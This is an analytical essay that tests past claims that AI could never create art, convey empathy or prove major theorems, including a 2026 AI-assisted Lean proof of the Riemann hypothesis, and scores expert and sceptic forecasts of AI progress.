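In February 2019 *MIT Technology Review* published *A philosopher argues that an AI can't be an artist*, in which Sean Dorrance Kelly of Harvard wrote that human creative achievement "will not succumb to advances in artificial intelligence". Kelly discussed DeepBach, a program whose imitations of Bach's chorales fooled many listeners, but did not count this as creativity. He argued that a great artist changes what a community values, as Arnold Schoenberg did when he gave up traditional harmony. In his view, we can credit someone with that only if we can see the work as a response to the community's needs, so a monkey that typed out *Othello* by accident would not be a great playwright.

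In 2021 Angus Fletcher, a professor of literature at Ohio State University, published what he called a logical proof that computers will never read or write literature, and a popular version in the magazine Nautilus, *Why Computers Will Never Write Good Novels*. He argued that stories depend on cause and effect, and that the part of a computer that calculates handles only timeless statements such as "A equals B". He concluded that no program running on it can reason from causes to effects, as a brain can.

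Fletcher's proof has a gap, because a program that combines billions of a circuit's operations can express "therefore" even if a single circuit cannot. A weather forecast, for example, follows causes and effects, and ordinary computers make one by storing the time as a number and calculating each state of the atmosphere from the one before.

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024), of the University of Pittsburgh, tested whether readers could tell AI poems from human ones. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 for poems in the style of ten poets, from Chaucer to the living American poet Dorothea Lasky, and used the first poems it produced rather than picking the best. They gave 1,634 people ten poems each, five by a real poet and five imitations, and asked which were which. People were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a second experiment, 696 people rated the poems on qualities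 such as beauty and rhythm. Those told nothing about who wrote them generally preferred the imitations. People gave lower ratings to poems they were told an AI had written.

Most of these participants rarely read poetry. Porter and Machery suspected that they liked the imitations for being easier to understand, and that they mistook the difficulty of real poems for a machine's incoherence. So the study shows that a 2022 model could please casual readers, but it is weak evidence of what a critic would think.

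In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), Tuhin Chakrabarty and Paramveer Dhillon compared 28 writers with graduate training in creative writing with three leading models. The writers and models wrote passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors. Expert judges, who did not know the source, preferred the human passage 82.7% of the time when the models had only a prompt to work from. When the researchers trained a model further on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI passage 62% of the time. Ordinary readers preferred the AI passages in both cases.

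That is strong evidence that a machine can write a good short passage. It also counts against Fletcher's reason, which would apply to a page of fiction as much as to a novel. The experiments do not disprove his claim about novels, because a novelist has to keep a plot and its characters going for hundreds of pages, and a test of 450 words does not measure that.

Kelly could accept all these results, because the passages and poems imitated established styles. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) had about 300 people write very short stories and gave some of them ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with those ideas as more creative on average, but those stories were also more alike than the ones people wrote unaided. That similarity gives some support to Kelly's doubt that a machine could be the next Schoenberg.

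Go is a better example of a machine changing a tradition. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. After programs overtook people in 2016, the players' decisions improved markedly, and they more often made moves nobody had played before. Kelly could reply that the rules of Go settle what counts as winning, whereas Schoenberg changed what people counted as good music. Part of his claim is testable, since we could observe whether a community of artists takes up a style that began with a machine. Whether the machine would then be an artist or only the source of a style depends on how that community chooses to describe it.

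### Empathy

In July 2023 Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, published *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, a comment in *Nature Human Behaviour*. She accepted that a chatbot might find the right words. But she argued that a person who comforts us also shares something of what we feel and chooses to spend limited time and attention on us, and that a machine's words lack this authentic care, however well they imitate it.

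By then, chatbots could write replies that health professionals rated as empathetic. That April, John Ayers and colleagues had published a study comparing ChatGPT's answers to 195 medical questions from Reddit with the answers doctors had posted there. Health professionals, who did not know who had written each answer, preferred ChatGPT's in 78.6% of their evaluations. They rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'. The doctors were volunteers whose answers averaged about 50 words, against about 200 for ChatGPT, so part of the gap may reflect how much time they had.

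Dariya Ovsyannikova and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments in which 556 people read short accounts of personal experiences and compared replies from AI and humans. Participants rated the AI replies as more compassionate, even when they knew who had written each one and even when the human replies came from trained crisis-line workers.

But people rate a reply lower when they know an AI wrote it. Yidan Yin and colleagues (2024) found that replies from Microsoft's Bing Chat made people feel more heard than replies from other people, but that people felt less heard if they believed a reply came from an AI. Perry tested this herself with Matan Rubin and others (2025), in nine studies with 6,282 participants. An AI wrote the replies, but the researchers told some people that a person had written them. Those who believed this found the same kind of reply more empathetic and supportive, and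 felt better after reading it. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling or care. People who wanted emotional engagement consistently chose a person over an AI.

These findings are compatible. Rubin's team kept the writer the same and changed only the label, so they measured only the label's negative effect. Ovsyannikova's team compared different texts, and the AI's texts were apparently good enough to outweigh that effect. Her participants were also judging replies to other people's troubles, which may make it matter less whether the writer really cares.

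If "convey" in Perry's claim means that the recipient feels cared for, machines have done it, most easily when the recipient wrongly believes that a human is writing. If it means that somebody actually cares, no rating can test it, because a rating measures only what the reader feels or believes. Her experiments show that people value care and respond to signs of it, but they can't show whether a machine cares. In this respect her claim resembles Geoffrey Jefferson's demand for a sonnet written from felt emotion.

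Writers still treat the two parts as one. Nadin (2026), in *There's one thing AI will never be able to replace*, points out that the payments company Klarna brought back human customer service after relying heavily on AI, and says that anxious customers wanted to feel that somebody understood their circumstances. One company's reversal is reasonable evidence that some people currently want a person, but weak evidence for "never", since better chatbots or changed habits could alter what customers accept.

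### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

The physicist Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that no computer can have mathematical insight. His argument developed one that J. R. Lucas had based on Gödel's theorem.

1. Suppose that some program, F, can prove exactly those statements of arithmetic that human mathematicians can know to be true.
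2. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence, G, that in effect says "F cannot prove G". If F is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, then F cannot prove G, and G is therefore true.
3. We know that our own mathematical reasoning is sound, so we know that F, which captures it, is consistent.
4. We therefore know that G is true.
5. F cannot prove G, so we know something that F cannot prove. This contradicts the supposition, so no such program exists.

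The standard objection, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam made against a similar argument in 1960, is to step 3. Gödel's theorem shows that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this conditional statement itself. To know that G is true, we would have to know that F is consistent. A program that matched everything mathematicians can know might be enormous, and nobody could tell by reading it that it was consistent. Trusting our own reasoning doesn't help unless we also know that F describes it, and Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1967 that we might be machines without knowing which machine. We can also be wrong to trust our reasoning. Gottlob Frege thought the principles of his system of arithmetic were sound until Bertrand Russell showed him a contradiction in 1902.

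In 1994 Penrose tried to get around this by having the mathematician suppose "I am F" and reason from there, without having to check F. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the contradiction comes from assuming that we know our own reasoning is sound. That assumption leads to a contradiction whether or not the reasoner is a machine, so the contradiction can't show that we are not machines.

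Like Lucas's argument, Penrose's would tell us very little about what machines will fail at, even if it worked. It would show that each program has a sentence of a peculiar kind that it can't prove, but not that any famous open problem is such a sentence. If a program has checked a proof step by step against fixed rules, then by definition a formal system can prove the theorem. So a computer-checked proof of a great conjecture cannot refute Penrose, but his argument never gave a reason to expect that machines would not find one.

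### The mathematics of 2026

OpenAI announced in May 2026 that its model had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerned how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be the same distance apart (The Washington Post, *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, 2026). The mathematician Tim Gowers said that the model had used some highly non-trivial human mathematics, but that no human had been credited with the solution and none should be.

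In September OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations for fluid flow can break down, or "blow up". The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The credit was disputed. Fortune (2026) reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used OpenAI and Anthropic models to find a strikingly similar solution to one portion of the problem. On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds more results, with counts ranging from 377 to 722.

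The most famous open problem was the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number (one with a real and an imaginary part) and returns another. Bernhard Riemann guessed that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every input that gives zero has a real part of ½. If so, the number of primes up to any large number stays very close to a simple estimate.

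In May 2026, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said in Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* that nothing was happening on the hypothesis and that he didn't really expect anything to happen. In August, an Anthropic employee who was not a mathematician asked Claude to resolve it and left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude failed, but proved something new about a related problem, which Anthropic described as an unintended byproduct of the request. The headline on Howlett's article, *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, was accurate and remained so for three months.

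One of OpenAI's October results was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that the zeros lie no more than ⅜ from the line on which Riemann conjectured they lie. On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis and a generalisation of it. He published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. Written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages.

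Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had set out what to check in such a proof: whether the formal statement matches the ordinary one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it relies on a bug in Lean's core (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Within a day, the Lean community ran checks for all of these, using several independently written checking programs, and declared "full confidence" in the proof (Slashdot 2026, *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities*). People had found bugs in Lean before, but Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had been withdrawn.

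Forecasters were badly wrong about the date. The table collects estimates from the preceding year, including those from the forecasting website Metaculus.

| Who and when | Question | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of 339 experts, November 2025 | Will AI solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040? | 60% |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | When will someone settle the Riemann hypothesis? | 2040s |
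| Forecasters with strong records, autumn 2026 | Will anyone solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year? | 10% |
| Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, October 2026 | When might an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis come? | 2050 |
| Metaculus, mid-November 2026 | When will someone settle the Riemann hypothesis? | 2035 |

The first row comes from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), whose authors include the forecasting researchers Philip Tetlock and Ezra Karger. The 2026 result is consistent with its 60% estimate for 2040, but the experts evidently thought there was a good chance it would take longer. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports the 10% estimate and Tao's guess. The Metaculus figures are in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, which warns that many forecasters there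 don't keep their numbers up to date, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though still much later than 2026.

### "A human guided it"

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but objected to reports that AI had done it alone. He argued that the proof took months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician and that, as far as he could tell, current AI "could *not* have done it on its own".

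He is right about the guidance. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says that the result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding Claude. Alpöge said in his announcement that he steered Claude towards combining two ideas from a simpler setting, using a method mathematicians had already used to prove a relative of the hypothesis. Claude then "far outpaced" him near the end. For example, it proposed a chain of transformations whose length grew as the square root of the range of numbers under study, a step he expected to astonish other mathematicians. By his account, both supplied important ideas.

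Marcus's point therefore applies to this proof but not to machine mathematics in general. According to Quanta Magazine, most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, and the employee behind Anthropic's August result was not a mathematician. A month before Alpöge's announcement, Tao wrote in *Math 2.0* (2026) that the person prompting the AI increasingly often needs no special expertise. A British report from the same month, quoted in Tao's *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* (2026), lists "providing key ideas" among the human contributions that "will remain essential". That may be true of the field as a whole, but it was already doubtful as a claim about every important theorem, since nobody had credited a human with the solution to Erdős's problem.

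It will be difficult to test whether the AI of November 2026 could have proved the Riemann hypothesis alone, since later models may learn the proof in training. An open problem of similar difficulty would be a better test.

Marcus also compared the proof to Deep Blue's victory. He saw it as an impressive feat that would not carry over to much else, because Claude relied on Lean and on mathlib, a large library of formal mathematics that people had built over years. Lean mostly checks arguments, so Claude's reliance on these tools doesn't explain how it found one. But reliable checking lets a system try many ideas and discard the bad ones, which is harder in business or biology. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that checkable methods would help more in mathematics than elsewhere, and Tao likewise contrasts AI's success in mathematics with its weaker performance on tasks that are subjective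 or depend on the physical world.

Two days after the announcement, he said that no new techniques had emerged, as far as he had heard, but it was too soon to know. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline read as if an insane person had written it, and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously.

### "Nobody understands it"

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, accept that formal checking can establish that a theorem is true. They object that a proof has traditionally also contained ideas that one mathematician can explain to another, and has let readers check the result without trusting anyone. Nobody can read 17 million lines, so people who accept the Riemann hypothesis on that basis are trusting software and those who ran it.

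They describe well what mathematicians have lost so far, but reading a proof is not always safer than running one. They acknowledge that ordinary proofs contain gaps and small mistakes. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. A human expert had been reading the draft for months. Within about eight hours, people using AI models had reported problems in it.

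A readable text can also mislead people about what a computer has checked. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof that accompanied it. Someone who followed the written argument would therefore not have understood the one Lean checked. The Riemann hypothesis had only a formal proof, so this confusion could not arise.

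The requirement that people understand a proof does not exclude AI. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through the quasi-Riemann proof. People may come to understand the longer Riemann proof too. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct its ideas for themselves, and Alpöge expects others to simplify it greatly. If either happens, the critics' objection to this proof will no longer apply, unless they say that only the human reconstruction was ever a proof, which would exclude machines by definition.

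### Did the critics move the goalposts?

The AI effect is the habit of no longer counting a task as intelligent once a machine does it. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of artificial intelligence, wrote in *Machines Who Think* (1979) that each new success draws a chorus of critics who say it isn't thinking. It is easy to accuse critics of this habit, because someone who has always held a stricter standard sounds just like someone who invented it to avoid admitting an error. The best way to tell them apart is to check whether the standard appeared in print before the result.

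| Standard | When someone stated it | Has AI met it? |
|---|---|---|
| An artist changes what a community values | Kelly in 2019, before the blind poetry and fiction studies of 2024 to 2026 | No clear case in art |
| Words of comfort must come from real care | Joseph Weizenbaum, ELIZA's author, held in 1976 that computers are alien to authentic human concerns; Perry's comment came after the first chatbot results | Untestable |
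| The machine works without a human guide | A Metaculus question from 2024; Marcus applied it to the Riemann proof after the announcement | Not by the Riemann proof; apparently by some other 2026 results |
| People can understand the proof | Thomas Tymoczko in 1979, about a computer-assisted proof; De Toffoli and Duede applied it to the Riemann proof | By the quasi-Riemann proof; not yet by the Riemann proof |
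| The method works well outside mathematics | Marcus, after the Riemann proof | Unsettled |

The demand for understanding seems the least likely to be a reaction to the result. The philosopher Tymoczko was responding to the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map. A computer checked far more cases for that proof than a person could work through. In May 2026 the Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that he would be thrilled by a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, "be it from an alien or God or AI", provided he could understand it. Mathematicians who are dissatisfied with Alpöge's proof for this reason have not changed their standard.

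Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability*, which opened in October 2024, already required an AI to work on its own and the result to be published in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters expected this to happen around December 2035. The Riemann proof does not meet those terms, but it does meet those of the expert panel's question, which accepted substantial help from AI.

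Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, recalls that in September 2024 Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might one day prove the hypothesis. Two years later, after AI had helped to prove it, Marcus stressed the role of the human guide and how little the result would change elsewhere. This response looks at least partly like the AI effect, because he had thought the ambition itself misleading. His warning about areas where answers are hard to check doesn't look like the AI effect, because by his own account he had already given it in 2024.

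People can be right to change a test after a machine passes it. Douglas Hofstadter learned something true about chess when he gave up his idea that playing it at the highest level would need general intelligence. Something similar may be true of the Riemann hypothesis. Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, said in 2024 that an AI able to prove it was "not one I'd want to meet", and that mathematicians' jobs would then be the least of our problems. Williams thinks such a proof could be a sign of dangerously powerful AI, but also that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics while struggling to plan a wedding. In the second case, a proof would be a poor sign of general ability, and people who say so now are correcting a mistake, though they would be more convincing if they also proposed a better sign.

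Critics can say what would count as success on the next famous problem before it is solved. P versus NP, another Millennium problem, asks whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. Aaronson calls it the "Final Boss" of mathematics and says he always thought it should hold that position. Mowshowitz reports that in the week after Alpöge's announcement, the odds of a solution before 2028 on a real-money betting market rose from about 5% to over 50%, which he considers an overreaction. Critics could say now whether a solution would count if an expert had guided the AI, or if it existed only in Lean.

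## How often do such claims fail when they are counted?

Nobody seems to have drawn a random sample of "cannot" claims and checked how each turned out. Doing so would require choosing a body of writing in advance, such as every article on computing in a few journals over twenty years, and recording every claim of impossibility in it, including the dull, forgotten ones. The nearest substitutes are lists of missed predictions, numerical forecasts, and the records of a few sceptics who put dates on their claims.

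### Lists of missed deadlines

Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) collects 44 failed predictions about AI and automation, made by 30 named people between 1950 and 2025. It classes 42 as too optimistic and two as too pessimistic. The two pessimistic predictions are Hubert Dreyfus's about chess and roboticist Rodney Brooks's about the end of deep learning by 2020.

This does not show that optimists are wrong 21 times as often as sceptics, because the list includes only failed predictions that had deadlines. Someone who wrote in 1960 that machines would never translate well had no deadline to miss. The classification is also shaky. David Levy is on the list for later chess bets that he lost by being too pessimistic, so there should be at least three pessimists. Brooks had predicted only that the popular press would start running stories about the end of deep learning.

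AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website that uses AI models to check its verdicts, includes successes too. By September 2026 it had settled five of its eleven forecasts and judged one of them correct. But its compilers choose the "loudest" predictions, and their grades are debatable. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them. The Ledger marks this wrong because the number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That refutes the advice, but the number of jobs doesn't measure whether a program reads scans better than a doctor.

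The one success, an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, is credited to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had a bet on it with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky was closer, having put the chance above 16% to Christiano's 8%, but neither had predicted that it would happen.

### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

Forecasts with probabilities are easier to score fairly. In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers about 32 tasks, such as folding laundry, writing Python code and winning at poker. For each task, the researchers estimated how many years it would be until there was a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it tried. Levermore (2023) checked the median answers in February 2023. To allow a year for the laboratory's work, he looked at what the researchers had expected within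 five and a half years.

He used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.2² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't, so one wrong forecast at 80% adds as much to the total as sixteen right ones. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

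The researchers scored 0.21, which is the figure used in the table. A second version of the analysis, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, gives 0.19. Levermore added up their probabilities and estimated that they had expected about nine of the 32 milestones by then. He judged that ten had been reached, but thought the true number could be from 7 to 15, because some milestones were hard to judge and laboratories may have kept some successes private.

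The last two rows of the table follow from his count of ten out of 32.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The researchers' median forecasts | 0.21 |
| 50% for every milestone | 0.25 |
| The researchers' dates, moved 1.5 times further away | 0.27 |
| The researchers' dates, moved 1.5 times closer | 0.29 |
| The researchers' dates, shuffled among the milestones | 0.31 |
| "Cannot be done in time": 0% for every milestone | 0.31 |
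| "Will be done in time": 100% for every milestone | 0.69 |

A sceptic who had said "not by 2023" with certainty in all 32 cases would have been right 22 times, but would still have had a worse Brier score than someone who said 50% each time, because the score penalizes confident errors heavily. An optimist who had said "by 2023" with certainty in every case would have scored far worse.

The researchers' score is less impressive than it looks, because giving all 32 milestones the same 31% chance would also have scored about 0.21. Choosing that figure would have required knowing that ten would be reached, which nobody could have known in 2016. The shuffled dates did much worse, which suggests that the researchers had some idea, though a rough one, of which tasks were easier. Of the eight milestones they thought at least as likely as not, four had been reached. The other four were folding laundry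 and three kinds of game, including Angry Birds. Of the 24 they thought less likely, six had been reached, including writing good Python code and transcribing speech as well as people do. They had given both even odds of being reached by 2026.

Since then, the errors have grown in one direction, with forecasts set too late. The researchers gave a 10% chance that AI would be proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals by 2026, and a 50% chance by 2066. The milestone also requires the AI to think up the theorems, and most of the famous results of 2026 settled questions that people had posed. A strict judge might therefore say it hasn't been reached, but the proofs still came decades ahead of the forecast. The researchers were about right on high-school essays, where they gave a 50% chance by 2023. Levermore marked that milestone as not reached on 1 March 2023, and two weeks later OpenAI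 released GPT-4, which got the top grade on an American history exam that includes essays.

How sceptical the researchers sounded also depended on how the question was worded. Those asked when AI would have an even chance of writing a top-forty song gave a median answer of ten years, while those asked how likely this was within ten years gave a median of 27.5%. Levermore compared the two wordings on ten tasks and found that asking for a probability made people more sceptical on five, less sceptical on two, and made no difference on three.

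AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. In 2022, the researchers surveyed gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. In 2023, after ChatGPT's release, that date was 2047.

### Exam scores

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 13% by June 2022 and about 50% in 2025. Google's Minerva reached 50% on the last day of June 2022. The forecasts were also too low for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, where the forecasters expected 57% and the best model reached about 68%. They were slightly too high for a third benchmark, which measures how well image classifiers withstand deliberate attempts to fool them.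 The forecasters expected about 70%, and the best result was 66%.

The Forecasting Research Institute published a larger study in 2025, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. It covered forecasts that 169 people made between June and October 2022 about AI, climate, pandemics and other subjects. Some were experts in those subjects, and others were "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate forecasting. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the two groups were equally accurate overall. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, however, both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more than the experts. Models scored higher than forecast on MATH, on MMLU and on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages.

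The same tournament had asked about the Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of an AI gold medal by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6%, close to Christiano's figure. A 2.3% forecast doesn't rule the event out, but careful forecasters rarely come closer to saying "cannot within three years." This is a reason for caution about trusting a good general forecasting record on questions about AI.

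### Sceptics who kept score

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a long list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robots, and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, so they are "cannot" claims with a time limit, like Levy's. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that they had held up well and that, if anything, he had been "a little too optimistic". In mid-2026 he scored seven more ahead of their dates in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, leaving 19 open.

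He was right that robots would not be helping elderly people in and out of bed by now. He was also right that the next big thing in AI after deep learning would get general recognition between 2023 and 2027. He counts language models as fulfilling that prediction, though he admits he had no idea what the next big thing would be.

Brooks's handling of driverless taxis is harder to accept. He predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would offer free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a restricted area. Waymo offers this now. Brooks leaves the prediction open because Waymo's remote staff can give instructions to a car that gets stuck, and he says companies had promised cars that drive themselves. He calls this kind of scoring "hemming and hawing". But he agrees to count services like Waymo's when he scores another prediction, that 50 big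 cities would not have such services before 2028. Counting them doesn't affect that score, because Waymo is nowhere near 50 cities. Most people in 2018 would probably have called a car with nobody at the wheel driverless, in which case the 2032 prediction has already failed.

Gary Marcus also scores his own predictions. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. Such scores can be much higher than independent ones, as the case of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and an optimist, shows. In 1999 he published a book of predictions for 2009. One review he commissioned counted 102 of 108 as correct, and another counted 127 of 147. Armstrong and colleagues split the predictions into 172 statements and gave them to nine volunteers in random order, and the volunteers rated only 42% as true or weakly true. Armstrong and colleagues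 still thought 42% was impressive, since many of the predictions were quite specific. Nobody seems to have tested Brooks's or Marcus's predictions this way.

### Bets with money on them

The two sides of a bet agree on terms beforehand, so neither can easily reinterpret the prediction later. In 2022 Elon Musk said that AI with the general abilities of a person would probably arrive by 2029, and Gary Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it would not. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) describes how others added to the stake. Musk, who never replied, would have won if AI managed three of five tasks, which included following a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

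Marcus did find an opponent in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (Marcus and Brundage, 30 December 2024) sets out the terms. Brundage wins if an agreed panel of judges decides that AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage's side of the bet is only worth taking for someone who is at least 91% sure of winning. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put his chance at 17%.

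Three of the ten tasks are to write Pulitzer-quality books, write Oscar-quality screenplays and make Nobel-quality discoveries, all with little or no human help. Brundage would lose the bet even if AI did the other seven. So if Marcus wins, that will be good evidence that Brundage was overconfident, but weak evidence that AI cannot do a given task. To test claims about individual tasks, we would need the judges to publish a verdict on each one.

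In September, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the ten. I doubt many mathematicians would now agree about the tenth task, the same conversion of proofs that he put to Musk. The bet does set a demanding test for it, though, since AI must succeed on 20 papers out of 20, from different areas.

The image bet has already ended. In June 2022, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but when asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Scott Alexander expected such mistakes to disappear within a few months, while a commenter called Vitor thought fixing them properly would take something close to full human-level AI. They bet $100 on whether, by 1 June 2025, the best image model could get three of five such descriptions exactly right, with ten attempts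 at each.

| Date | Model | Descriptions right | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 3 of 5, then 1 of 5 | Alexander, then professional image raters |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | The same raters |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Gwern, the agreed judge |

Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* tells this story, including Alexander's embarrassing claim of victory after three months. Alexander expected success within a few months, but it took at least two and a half years. Vitor was wrong that it would need a very different kind of AI. Forecasters on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) were also too optimistic, giving a 90% chance of success within 2023. Vitor conceded, but he complained that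 Alexander had adjusted the terms and announced results without consulting him, and Alexander apologised in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*.

Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, agreed that Alexander had won but denied that the model had mastered combining parts into wholes. He thought the five descriptions, which had been public for three years, could have been in the training data. He asked GPT-4o for a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and two other characters on a stage, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander replied that the model also succeeded on new descriptions about as hard as the old ones, and he had already shown it failing on a longer one. They disagree less than they seem to, because the model could reliably combine a few details in 2025 but not many. Marcus predicts that such failures will still be easy to find at the end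 of 2027.

### Errors in both directions

These forecasts differ too much to average, but it helps to see them together.

| Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|
| John Zimmer, president of the taxi company Lyft, 2016: most Lyft rides in self-driving cars by 2021 | Human drivers still gave nearly all of them | Too optimistic |
| Metaculus, for 2023: 90% chance that an image model wins Alexander's bet | Won in 2025 | Too optimistic |
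| Musk, April 2024: AI smarter than any one person by about the end of 2025 | Missed; in August 2026 he set a similar goal for the end of 2027 | Too optimistic |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 2025: AI writes 90% of code within three to six months | Later estimates at large companies were around 25–30% | Too optimistic |
| AI researchers, 2016: even odds of AI proving publishable theorems by 2066 | 2026, if a person may pose the question | Too pessimistic |
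| Professional forecasters, 2021: 13% on MATH by June 2022 | 50% | Too pessimistic |
| Superforecasters, 2022: 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | Gold in July 2025 | Too pessimistic |
| Vitor, 2022: no image model gets three of the five descriptions right by June 2025 | Five of five | Too pessimistic |

The optimists in the table tend to be executives talking about products and jobs, while several of the pessimistic errors concern written tests. Because the examples were hand-picked, the table can't show which error is more common. Among these examples, though, someone who corrected for one error by strongly favoring the opposite view would have been wrong about as often.

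### What the larger study found

Armstrong and colleagues worked from the closest thing to a systematic collection. Two researchers had searched the online literature for predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012 and found 257, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Those dates had a standard deviation of 26 years, even excluding dates beyond 2100. Experts agreed with one another no more than amateurs did. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the date of writing, which is near enough to be interesting and far enough off that few people will remember to check. The predictions that had already failed followed the same pattern.

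They think this is roughly what we should expect. Experts judge well when they get quick feedback on repeated, similar tasks, and people who forecast human-level AI get almost no such feedback. They also distinguish "grind", progress that comes from steady work and can be forecast quite well, from "insight", progress that needs a new idea and whose timing nobody can predict. In 2014 they gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of insight, asking how anyone could predict when it would be solved, and the forecasts of 2026 supported their point.

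They found overconfidence in every predictor they studied, including Dreyfus and the enthusiasts. They advise predictors to state their assumptions, prefer explicit models to intuition, make testable predictions and be less certain. The advice also applies to "cannot" claims, but their 95 dated predictions were about when human-level AI would arrive, so the spread of those dates doesn't give a failure rate for claims that machines would never do a particular thing.

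None of the other sources gives a failure rate either, and a larger survey would not help, because events can refute a claim that machines will never do something but cannot confirm it. Counting only the "never" claims that events have settled would therefore give a failure rate of 100%, however good the sceptics' judgement was.

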